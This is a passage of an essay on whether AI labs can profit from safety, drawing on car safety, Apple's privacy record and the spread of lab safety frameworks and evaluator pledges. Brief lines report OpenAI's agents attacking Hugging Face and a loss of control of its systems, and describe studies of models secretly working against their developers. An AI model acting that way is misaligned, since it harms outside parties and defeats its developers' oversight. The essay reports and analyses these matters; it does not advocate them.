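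Newer data suggest that the owners of very heavy vehicles don't gain much either. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) compared driver deaths in crashes between two recent vehicles. For cars lighter than the 4,000-pound average, an extra 500 pounds prevented 17 deaths a year among their own drivers per million registered vehicles and caused at most one more among the drivers they hit. For pickups heavier than average, it prevented less than one death among their own drivers and caused seven more among the drivers they hit. Moving from a tiny car to a medium one therefore protects the buyer and adds little danger for others, but buying an extra-heavy pickup for safety mostly endangers other people.

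### Ratings that counted weight

Crash ratings ignore weight by design. In a frontal test, the car hits a barrier, which is like hitting another car of the same weight. A small car with a top grade can therefore be more dangerous for its occupants than a large one with a worse grade. The federal safety agency tells buyers to compare overall scores only between vehicles of the same class and within 250 pounds of each other. A rating that counted weight would be more accurate for the buyer, and Duong and Scott estimated how it would affect everyone else.

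They had already found that a safety award raises a model's sales by about 11%. To add weight to the award, they needed to know how many awards 1,000 pounds is worth in protection. In two-car crashes in Texas, 1,000 pounds more in the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 0.034 percentage points, and they assumed that 1,000 pounds more in one's own vehicle lowers it by the same amount. In simplified form:

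adjusted award = award + (γ / δ) × (vehicle's weight − average weight)

Here γ is the protection from each additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight, and δ is the protection that an award represents. Multiplying γ/δ by the 11% gives 0.11 × 0.034 / 0.018, or about 0.21. So a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier would sell about 20% more because of the new rating alone.

That calculation uses 0.018 percentage points for the award's protection, but elsewhere in the paper Duong and Scott give 0.18, which produces the impossible 160% cut in deaths. With 0.018 the cut is about 16%, which is believable, so the 0.18 may be a misplaced decimal point. If 0.18 were right, counting weight would raise sales by only about 2% per 1,000 pounds.

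The rating would also set off an arms race in vehicle weight. It would compare each vehicle with the average, so a heavier average would make every existing car look less safe, and buyers would want heavier cars. Duong and Scott estimate that buyers would add about 7 pounds for every 100 pounds the average gained. New vehicles would always be heavier than those already on the road, and people in older, lighter cars would bear most of the risk.

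They put the cost to other drivers at about $213 million a year, equivalent to about 20 deaths at the value they assign to a life. They call the estimate imprecise, and it ranges from $174 million to $363 million depending on how quickly people replace their cars. Twenty is a tiny share of the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of a serious danger. But it does show that information can help the buyer and harm everybody else. An AI rating could have the same fault if it graded models on how well they help companies find weaknesses in their own software, because it would reward a skill that attackers also want.

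### Volvo and pedestrians

Pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them. In its 2001 test of the S60, Euro NCAP called the car's front "very stiff and unforgiving" and warned Volvo to pay much more attention to it. Two years later, the XC90 protected its passengers extremely well, with some of the best side-impact results up to then, but got only two stars for pedestrian protection. Euro NCAP considered that a fair result for such a big vehicle but again told Volvo to work harder.

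Volvo's pedestrian protection was fairly typical. In 2003, only two cars got three of the four possible pedestrian stars, according to Mondaq's *Car Trouble* (2003). About 67% of the cars that Euro NCAP tested in 2007 and 2008, excluding pickups and vans, got two pedestrian stars. By then most cars earned four or five stars for protecting adults inside. Euro NCAP was concerned that many manufacturers pursued high adult scores to attract buyers and compromised on safety elsewhere, according to What Car?'s *Euro NCAP changes crash ratings*. As the model predicts, carmakers were supplying the protection their customers paid for.

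Outside pressure did more than customers to improve protection for pedestrians. According to the European Commission, carmakers' associations first offered voluntary measures to make the fronts of cars safer. The European Parliament wanted a law as well, and a directive followed in November 2003. An older text on the Commission's road safety site called the industry's response on pedestrians "very poor" and predicted that it would improve only with legislation.

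In 2009, Euro NCAP replaced its separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians with a single overall rating (*New rating to play starring role in improving car safety*, 2009). A car needed a pedestrian score of at least 25% for five stars in 2009 and 40% from 2010 (Euro NCAP, 2010). The Chevrolet Cruze, one of the five top achievers of 2009, scored 96% for adults and 34% for pedestrians, so it would have missed five stars a year later. The Audi A4, another of the five, would have missed by one point.

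The single rating gave carmakers a commercial reason to protect people who weren't their customers. Suppose a buyer values five stars at 10, because she takes them as a sign that the car will protect her family, but values pedestrian protection itself at only 1. A carmaker that spends 3 on pedestrian protection to earn the fifth star then wins a sale it would otherwise lose. This works only while buyers rely on the star rating. A buyer who read the detailed scores could pick a cheaper four-star car that protected adults just as well.

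Volvo launched a system in 2010 that detected pedestrians and braked automatically, avoiding collisions at up to 35 kilometres per hour. In 2012 it added the first pedestrian airbag, on the V40 hatchback. According to Volvo, when seven sensors in the front of the car detect something resembling a human leg, the system releases the rear of the bonnet and the airbag lifts it ten centimetres. This leaves room for the bonnet to bend before a head hits the engine. The airbag also covers the hard edges around the windscreen. The V40 got the best Euro NCAP result up to then, thanks in part to the airbag, according to What Car?'s *Volvo's pedestrian airbag explained*. The timing suggests that Euro NCAP's new star ratings influenced Volvo, but it may have started developing the technology before them.

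By late 2013, Lex Kerssmakers, a senior vice president at Volvo, had said the pedestrian airbag would most likely not appear in other cars, according to *Volvo may drop pedestrian airbags* (Nicholson, 2013). He preferred automatic braking because it is better not to hit somebody at all. That is a good engineering reason, but the preference also fits the model, because a car that brakes for a child will also brake for the car in front and so protect the driver, while an airbag on the bonnet protects only the person outside.

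American carmakers also made their SUVs and pickups less deadly to other people, though buyers hadn't demanded it. These vehicles used to ride up over the crumple zones of smaller cars. Under a voluntary agreement that IIHS helped arrange, manufacturers changed the front ends from 2009 so that the energy-absorbing parts lined up with those of cars. People in cars had been 90% more likely to die in crashes with SUVs over 5,000 pounds than in crashes with other cars. In 2017–2022 they were 20% more likely. Stronger cars and side airbags explain some of the improvement.

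It makes sense that an institute funded by insurers arranged this, because insurers pay claims for people in both vehicles in a crash, while a buyer thinks about her own. In AI, only governments have a similar interest in reducing the total harm.

### Who gains from AI safety measures

AI safety measures vary in the same way, from those that work like seat belts to those that require the buyer to give something up.

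| Measure | What the buyer gains | What other people gain | Nearest equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer errors | Most of the benefit | Some, such as a patient whose doctor uses the model | A seat belt |
| Data protection | Fewer leaks, fines and lawsuits | Privacy for people whose records the buyer holds | An iPhone that blocks tracking |
| Refusal of weapons requests | Very little, and some legitimate requests fail | Protection from an attack | A pedestrian airbag |
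| Slower release | Usually a loss, because a better model arrives later | Time to prepare | A lighter car |

The market should reduce errors without much help, because b is larger than c. A hospital's patients don't choose its AI lab, but they still get data protection because the law holds the hospital responsible for their records, so much of the harm to them also harms the hospital. This is the best case for the fourth premise, that what buyers pay for also protects people who aren't buyers, but it depends on the law having imposed that duty first.

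For refusals, b is close to zero and can be negative, as when a model refuses to answer a virology student's honest question. For slower release, b is usually negative. The customers who had to wait for Anthropic's Mythos-class model also benefited from the delay, because they run software that attackers could have broken into. Customers would be even less supportive of a delay that protects only strangers, such as one to check whether a model could help make a virus.

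### Why buyers might pay for it anyway

Business customers fear liability and scandal. If a company's chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, the company will be in the news even if nobody gets hurt, and its lawyers will worry about the next case. So b for refusals is larger than the table suggests, which probably explains why ordinary companies want models that refuse hateful or criminal requests.

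The fear works well for harms that somebody can trace to the company and that it could afford to pay for, but much less well for catastrophes. At $10.7 million per death, an engineered epidemic that killed a million people would cause a loss of $10.7 trillion, which is about five times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading and more than any court could collect. A customer also has less to fear when the criminal used some other account.

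Cars are a discouraging precedent for liability. White's working paper argues that negligence law holds drivers of heavy and light vehicles to the same standard of care, so careful drivers don't pay for the extra damage a heavy vehicle does. Some states use no-fault systems, which don't penalise heavy vehicles at all, and the most common minimum for liability insurance was only $25,000. In August 2003, a British article on Mondaq found no reported product liability cases by injured pedestrians against a carmaker. Courts could treat AI labs more strictly, but they would have to do better than they did with cars, which killed people every day.

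Another reply is Dario Amodei's point about "synergies", that the methods that make a model reliable may also make it controllable. Automatic braking shows that such overlaps exist. But a method can work on tasks that the customer can check and fail when the model is more capable than the people checking it, and the customer would have no reason to pay for a method that works in both cases. Following instructions also helps outsiders only if the instructions are decent. A model that reliably does what it is asked will also do what a criminal asks, so refusals need separate work.

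Employees and governments can also reward a lab for protecting strangers. A researcher who worries about catastrophe may accept less money to work at a careful lab. If 1,000 researchers each gave up $100,000 a year (invented figures), the lab would save $100 million a year because of its concern for people who will never be its customers. Good researchers are scarce, so their views probably have more influence than those of a typical group their size.

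Governments can use taxes, regulation and their own purchasing to get more people using safer products. Euro NCAP's slides on car safety give a Danish tax incentive and Sweden's policy on buying government cars as examples. A government could likewise buy AI only from labs that test for catastrophic risks. But governments are also customers with their own needs, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026.

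### Whether a safety brand speeds up the race

A safety-branded AI lab could make its rivals more dangerous by making them hurry, whereas Volvo's seat belt didn't make Fords more dangerous. Money from customers and investors pays for computing power, which the lab uses to build stronger models, and rivals may respond by building faster and testing less. The money its safety brand attracts would then contribute to the harm the lab promises to prevent. Anthropic also pays some of its revenue directly to rivals to rent computing power.

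Heavy cars are a better comparison for safety-branded AI labs. A family that buys a bigger SUV to protect its children gives other families a reason to buy bigger ones too. Duong and Scott estimated that buyers add 7 pounds to their own vehicles for every 100 pounds added to other people's. Nobody seems to have estimated how much AI labs speed up when a competitor does.

Critics of Anthropic argue that people who worried about safety helped start the race they now say they want to make safer. Before co-founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei led the work at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, he argued that the company should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. GPT-3 then drew other labs' attention to large models.

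That history is more evidence about the founders than about the safety brand. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off the commercial rush. But the idea that one more lab made little difference was easier to believe when Anthropic was small than it is now, when Anthropic competes with OpenAI for the lead among business customers.

The brand may make this worse by attracting people who wouldn't otherwise have helped build powerful AI. If Anthropic's early investors and researchers would have stayed away from a less careful lab, their concern for strangers has led them to help make models stronger. The lab can spend the $100 million that careful researchers give up in the example above on computing power or on safety tests.

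Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so careful developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to careless ones. Its leaders also argue that a lab needs powerful models to study their dangers, and must be commercially important before rivals and governments will listen to it.

An invented example shows what this answer depends on. Suppose the first lab to build an extremely powerful AI causes a catastrophe 20% of the time if it is careless and 10% of the time if it is careful. Without the careful lab, the risk is 20%. If the careful lab joins and has a 30% chance of getting there first, the risk falls to

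0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

But if the extra competition raises every lab's risk by more than about 18%, the total goes back above 20% and the careful lab has done harm by joining. With a 50% chance of getting there first, the careful lab could raise everyone's risk by a third without pushing the total above 20%. But a stronger lab probably also puts more pressure on its rivals, so this doesn't show that growth is better. The example also leaves out any safety practices that rivals copy.

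The case for Anthropic joining the race depends mostly on the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. If the other labs would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, its competition adds no risk and joining was clearly right. This was hard to know in 2021, when few companies were building very large language models. The claim is more plausible today, with several rich companies racing, but Anthropic helped bring that race about, so this doesn't prove that its entry made no difference.

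Anderson and Auffhammer proposed making all cars lighter together, since a uniform cut of 1,000 pounds shouldn't cause any more deaths. They compared this to nuclear disarmament. Anthropic's condition for slowing down, that the whole industry does the same, follows similar logic. The condition is reasonable for a lab in an arms race, but a lab that didn't want to slow down would also set it.

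## Whether rivals copy the safety leader

Anthropic will slow down only if its rivals do, and it hopes they will copy many of its other practices. But a lab that sells safety has to be safer than its competitors, so it loses part of its selling point each time they copy it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a lab K to develop and brings in extra profit of p a month until rivals copy it after T months. The lab comes out ahead only if

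p × T > K

If a safety measure costs a lab $100 million and earns it $20 million a month until rivals copy it (both figures are invented), the lab needs a lead of more than five months to profit. If rivals catch up in three months, the lab loses $40 million, although everybody gets the protection sooner. If they never catch up, the lab does very well, but the other labs' customers stay unprotected. Patents exist to guarantee inventors a lead, and Volvo seems to have given its lead away.

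But when customers dislike a measure, such as holding back a new model, p is negative and the lab loses money every month it acts alone. It then wants rivals to copy it as fast as possible, for its shareholders' sake as well as the public's. A safety-branded lab therefore needs to stay ahead on measures that attract customers, while it needs rivals to copy the rest, which include most measures that protect people who aren't its customers.

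### How seat belts spread

Volvo's three-point belt went on sale in Sweden at the end of the 1950s. By 1961, more than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had safety belts, according to the German Patent and Trade Mark Office. Volvo sold far fewer than three-quarters of the country's cars, so other makers or their dealers must have been fitting belts years before Swedish law required it. This is roughly what a race to the top should look like. But the figure covers belts of every type, so it doesn't show how many makers had adopted Volvo's design.

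Germany took much longer. Its carmakers could presumably have used the same design, but the government didn't require belts in new cars until January 1974. Wearing them became compulsory in 1976, with no fine for breaking the rule, and many Germans objected that it restricted their freedom or that nobody had proved belts worked. About 60% of people wore them. In August 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and usage rose to over 90%.

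The fine probably saved a lot of lives. If a belt cuts the risk of death by 45%, the American estimate, 60% use prevents about 27% of the deaths that would happen if nobody wore one, and 90% use prevents about 40%. The gain may have been larger, because people who held out until 1984 were probably less careful drivers than those who already wore belts.

The open patent can't explain that jump, since the design hadn't changed for 25 years. The patent did remove one obstacle for manufacturers, and in Sweden, where customers accepted belts, they spread without a law. But German law allowed lap belts on rear seats until July 2004, more than four decades after Volvo introduced a better design. I suspect the open patent mattered most in the early years, when few carmakers were interested, and that laws drove most of the adoption afterwards.

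Many Germans wore seat belts only under the threat of a fine, even though a belt protects the person wearing it. AI labs would probably need at least as much pressure to adopt measures that mostly protect strangers.

### Google's answer to Apple

Google didn't need anyone's permission to copy Apple's tracking rule. It controls Android, which runs on most of the world's phones and gives each one an advertising number much like Apple's. It also controls Chrome, the most popular web browser. Chrome accepts third-party cookies, small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on different websites, while Apple's Safari has blocked them by default since March 2020.

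In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years, after it had built replacements in a project called Privacy Sandbox. One of these, Topics, was designed to let the browser infer a user's interests from the sites she visited and share only a few broad subjects, such as fitness, with advertisers. In February 2022, ten months after Apple's pop-up arrived, Google promised to bring Privacy Sandbox to Android. It criticised other platforms for restricting tracking too bluntly and said it would keep the existing advertising tools for at least two years.

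Google postponed removing third-party cookies from Chrome three times. In July 2024 it gave up on removing them and proposed letting users choose whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped its plan to ask users in a separate prompt. In October 2025 it retired the Privacy Sandbox name and most of the replacement technology in Chrome and on Android.

Google copied one small part of Apple's approach. Since late 2021, Android users who find the right setting can delete their advertising ID, and apps then receive a string of zeros. iPhones had offered roughly the same option since 2016. Apple's main change in 2021 was to require apps to ask every user for permission to track them, and Google never matched it.

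The obvious explanation is that Google depends on advertising revenue, but competition regulators also made imitation harder. Britain's regulator opened an investigation in 2021 because it worried that Google would hurt smaller advertising companies by removing cookies while keeping its own huge store of data. Google then made binding promises about how it would proceed. The French, Italian and German cases against Apple would also have given Google's lawyers good reason to advise against putting Apple's question on Android.

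Apple has kept its privacy advantage for more than five years, and most of the world's phone owners have gained nothing from it. Volvo's seat belt, by contrast, was cheap to copy and ended up in every carmaker's cars. In both cases, the cost of copying predicted what rivals did better than the quality of the idea.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Publishing a frontier safety framework is easy. In September 2023 Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "the first policy of its kind". If tests find that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the policy requires Anthropic to put stronger safeguards in place before going further. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article very critical of the company, accepts that the policy came first and that other leading labs followed with their own.

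| Date | Framework | What it shared with Anthropic's | How it differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tests for dangerous abilities, with limits on releasing and developing risky models | OpenAI called it a beta, and also covered persuasion |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability thresholds with matching safeguards | Google DeepMind called it exploratory, aimed to have it working by early 2025, and left itself alternatives to a pause |
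| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, by 16 companies | A promise not to develop or release a model if its risks stayed above a set threshold | Each company chose its own thresholds, with no penalty for breaking the promise |

OpenAI followed Anthropic after three months and Google DeepMind after eight. OpenAI's first version wasn't obviously weaker than Anthropic's, and it was broader in one respect, because it covered persuasion. Google DeepMind's was weaker, because if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company could do more testing instead of pausing.

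Later changes mostly loosened the rules, and labs that watch each other closely can copy loopholes as easily as safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories it tracked. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague first drafts of safety frameworks. He compares them to an early version of a product, released to find its faults, and thinks critics should look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they settle the open questions. He isn't a neutral judge, since he is married to Daniela Amodei and later joined Anthropic. His argument is still sensible for a field with so little experience. Its weakness is that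 customers complain when a new version of software is worse, but few of them read safety frameworks, and a lab can call almost any retreat a revision.

Dubach argues that the labs may have developed their similar frameworks in parallel, under the same pressure from regulators, rather than by following Anthropic's example. The dates give him some support. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) asked them what they had done since. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the answers, couldn't tell whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments. In autumn 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. METR,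 then called ARC Evals, was also promoting if-then policies to the industry, so the idea wasn't Anthropic's alone.

The Seoul commitments set the Paris summit of February 2025 as a deadline, and Meta and xAI published their first frameworks in the days before it. Government pressure explains that timing much better than Anthropic's example, which they could have followed at any point in the previous 17 months. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the dates fit both explanations. I think Anthropic probably gave its closest competitors a model to work from and made them move sooner, while governments got other companies to publish frameworks that they would otherwise have published much later or not at all.

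Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and new capabilities spread between labs. As of May 2026, he thought capabilities were spreading faster, though he measured neither. The test is good in principle, but a rival can publish a safety framework within three months, and outsiders can't tell from it whether the lab would actually stop.

### How a practice travels between labs

Customers may influence imitation less than the race to the top suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that something similar sometimes happens with customers or the media.

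This mechanism is believable because a lab notices at once when it loses a good researcher, while a lost customer could have left for many reasons. But Amodei is describing his own company's success from memory, and he doesn't name a practice that spread this way. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates praise the practice because they want the job. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits, though that mistake would usually be useful.

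If Amodei is right, rivals can copy Anthropic even if few buyers pay for safety, so the fifth premise, that rivals raise their standards in response, would no longer depend on the first. Researchers would reward labs for protecting strangers, which customers have little reason to do. Researchers can also judge a lab's practices better than a bank's purchasing department can. Still, job candidates can see whether a lab has published a policy much more easily than whether managers follow it, so they probably push hardest for the safety measures they can see.

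Thezvi's more basic objection is that Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry. He thinks the safety practices it is spreading are still "woefully inadequate", so they aren't worth the extra speed. He adds that a lab could set an example from second place. The early history supports him, because Anthropic was well behind OpenAI when it published its policy in 2023.

### The evaluator pledge

The latest practice to spread is embedded evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that the industry had to improve its models more slowly, and promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman quickly replied that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

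Both companies found the promise harder to carry out. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had called for "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed people, that as late as 5 October both labs were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

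Anthropic moved first, but its first step was weak. On 18 September it named Accenture as an evaluator, with each company expecting to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. Anthropic admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The more important step came on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the top one.

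OpenAI announced its version on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed up four outside groups for short pilots. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception. METR will study one large training run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

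These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and none could read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. She also said only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Approved employees can speak to Apollo, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a serious conversation with anyone else who approaches its team, so an employee can't easily report a problem quietly. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

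OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce already plans a longer follow-up in early 2027. OpenAI may be more generous than Anthropic in one respect. It offers assessors source code where an evaluation needs it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, while Anthropic keeps the design of its models from METR. Overall, though, OpenAI has copied the idea and the name but, so far, much less of the access.

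It is also unclear how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI was under pressure to let outsiders in. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state called a loss of control of the company's systems. When OpenAI announced its pilots, it linked them to the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise.

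Even so, the accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, and Anthropic may well have influenced it. If so, the practice spread through politics more than through the market. The accord is also weaker than what Amodei asked for, because a company can satisfy it by hiring an auditor who isn't based in its offices.

### Why ask for binding rules?

Anthropic would have little need for legislation if the market rewarded safety and rivals copied whatever it rewarded, but its chief executive has been asking for legislation since 2023. In 2025 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, such as California's, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Those laws are probably the best evidence that a leader's practice can spread, because they turned something close to a voluntary policy from 2023 into a legal requirement. But they leave the content of the framework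 largely to the lab. In California a lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the United States should treat the most powerful models as it treats aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Amodei said he changed his mind because Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, had shown that the risks were real.

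He had been more cautious about detailed legislation in 2024, when he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He had learned from Anthropic's own policy how easily rules go wrong. He wrote that 95% of the effort can go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95% figure looks illustrative, not measured. Labs that imitate a flawed framework will also copy its blind spots, though a company can rewrite its policy faster than a legislature can amend a law.

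Critics suspect a simpler motive, since a limit on the pace of AI development would suit a company that is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. He doesn't think the leader should decide the pace, even if its concern is genuine.

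saanyaojha, in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*, replies that Amodei was making these arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is true of the remedy as well as the warnings. In July 2023, when Anthropic was far behind, he recommended in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and government experts. By 2025 he was asking mostly for disclosure, and he returned to mandatory testing in 2026, when Anthropic had caught up. His explanation is that the dangers became clearer that year, and they did. A critic can still find the timing convenient, but Amodei clearly didn't think of the idea only once his company was winning.

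The details of his proposal also give some evidence in his favour. The government could block Anthropic's own models, a serious danger for a company that the Pentagon had declared a supply-chain risk only months earlier. Limits based on computing power also spare small companies. The laws in California and New York, which Anthropic supported, apply their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, though startups dispute that these limits protect them. The heaviest burden would fall on Anthropic's direct rivals, and Anthropic would bear roughly the same burden.

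A law probably appeals to Anthropic commercially because it would impose equal costs on its competitors. A lab loses far less money from a delay if its competitors have to wait too, because customers have nowhere better to go and most of the revenue still arrives later. A law would therefore remove much of the financial penalty for caution, which Amodei can want for both his shareholders and the public. In his November essay he wrote that the risks depend partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

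Such a law would also weaken Anthropic's brand by making it harder to sell Claude as the safe choice. If the government tested every frontier model and blocked those that failed, a bank could assume that all the labs were about equally safe, as passengers do with big airlines. Amodei is asking for the law anyway, so either he cares more about the rules than about that selling point, or he has concluded that customers mostly pay for something other than safety.

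## What the promise is worth when keeping it is expensive

The sixth premise is that labs will keep their safety promises even when breaking them would be more profitable or less trouble. The public depends on this unless a law holds every lab to its promises. The best tests are occasions when a company had such a reason to break a promise. Volvo's history offers few, since its rigged Bear Foot advertisement was dishonest but didn't involve a decision to build weaker cars. Apple's offers more, because governments wanted its customers' data and Google wanted their searches.

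### The locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5C, but didn't know the passcode. An iPhone makes people wait after several wrong guesses, and its owner can set it to erase everything after ten. In February 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software without these limits, so that the FBI could enter codes by computer. The phone takes about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken less than 15 minutes.

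Tim Cook refused because the same software could open other iPhones. In late March the Justice Department dropped the case because an outside firm had found another way into the phone, which Senator Dianne Feinstein later said cost $900,000. No higher court decided whether Apple had to obey.

Refusing was less popular than people now remember. In a Pew poll that February, 51% of Americans thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it shouldn't. But refusing did Apple little harm. The FBI could take Apple to court but had no practical way to stop it selling phones, and customers worldwide would have heard if Apple had given in.

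Apple's promise also had a gap, because Apple held the keys to data in iCloud, its online storage service, and gave the FBI the gunman's iCloud data. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to let customers lock their iCloud backups so that even Apple couldn't read them. The FBI had objected to the plan, though Reuters couldn't establish that this was why Apple dropped it. Apple offered the option, called Advanced Data Protection, in December 2022. Until then, most of the data on a customer's phone was much better protected on the phone than in the backup.

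### Chinese customers' data

A Chinese law that took effect in 2017 requires many companies to store Chinese users' data in China. In February 2018 Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province and stored the encryption keys in China too. Chinese police, who had previously needed to go through the American legal system to get at an account, could now use Chinese courts.

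Apple said that it had argued against the law, that its only choices were to comply or close iCloud in China, and that it kept control of the encryption keys. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Chinese state employees ran the computers in the data centre, and that Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere because China wouldn't allow it. The newspaper found no proof that the government had read anyone's data, but the experts it consulted thought it would be almost impossible for Apple to prevent this.

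Greater China, which Apple defines to include Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in about $52 billion in the company's 2018 financial year, a fifth of its revenue. Contractors in China also assembled most iPhones. Apple could reasonably reply that its Chinese customers would have been no safer with a local brand. Anthropic similarly defends building powerful AI by arguing that less careful companies would otherwise build it. This argument can be correct, but it would also excuse almost any concession that leaves a company slightly better than its worst competitor.

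### Photo scanning and British encryption

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people uploaded to iCloud. Each iPhone would turn a photo into a short code, designed to stay the same if somebody resized the picture, and compare it with codes from child protection groups. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then check the pictures and report the owner. Apple estimated a one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging an account.

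More than 90 organisations asked Apple to abandon the plan. They feared that a government would make Apple add codes for other pictures, such as protest posters. Apple promised to refuse, but critics could cite its compliance with government demands in China. Apple postponed the system within a month of announcing it and dropped it in December 2022.

Apple's decision to drop its plan to scan users' photos for child abuse images is the best evidence that a brand can make a company keep its promises. Google and Microsoft already scanned photos on their own servers, and few people objected, presumably because neither company had advertised that your photos stay on your phone. Dropping the plan cost Apple almost no revenue, but it harmed other people. In December 2024, a woman whose abuse images had circulated on Apple's devices sued the company for abandoning the system, on behalf of a group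 that could include 2,680 victims.

The next dispute was over Advanced Data Protection. The Washington Post reported that in January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide a way to read data protected by the feature, including the data of people outside Britain. British law forbids companies from revealing such orders. In February Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the order at a special tribunal.

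Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the government had issued a new order limited to British users. At the end of 2025, customers in Britain still couldn't turn the feature on. Apple had kept its word not to build a back door, but its British customers had lost the protection anyway. They kept the standard encryption on some data, such as passwords and health records, but Apple could read their backups and photographs, so it could be made to hand them over.

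### What Google pays

Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's web browser, according to documents from the US government's monopoly case against Google. A Google witness revealed that the payment was 36% of the advertising revenue from searches in Safari. Apple had told people they were its customers, not its product, but it was taking a share of what advertisers paid to reach them through those searches.

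The payment was about 5% of Apple's revenue that year and, because it cost almost nothing to earn, about 17% of its operating profit. It was also twice what Meta expected to lose from App Tracking Transparency.

Cook defended the arrangement in 2018 by saying that Google's search engine was the best and Safari limited how much websites could track people. His defense is partly fair, since most customers would probably pick Google anyway. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. In September 2025 he banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying, and Google appealed in January 2026.

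### When Apple gave way

A company that cared only about money would keep a promise if

cost of keeping it < p × L

where p is the chance that customers notice a breach and L is the business the company would then lose. In the FBI case the cost was mostly legal fees and publicity, p was close to 1, and L was potentially huge. In China the cost could have reached tens of billions of dollars a year. Everybody could know about the breach, but L was small, because customers elsewhere lost nothing. Google's payment is similar. Apple would have had to give up $20 billion to avoid something that few of its customers minded.

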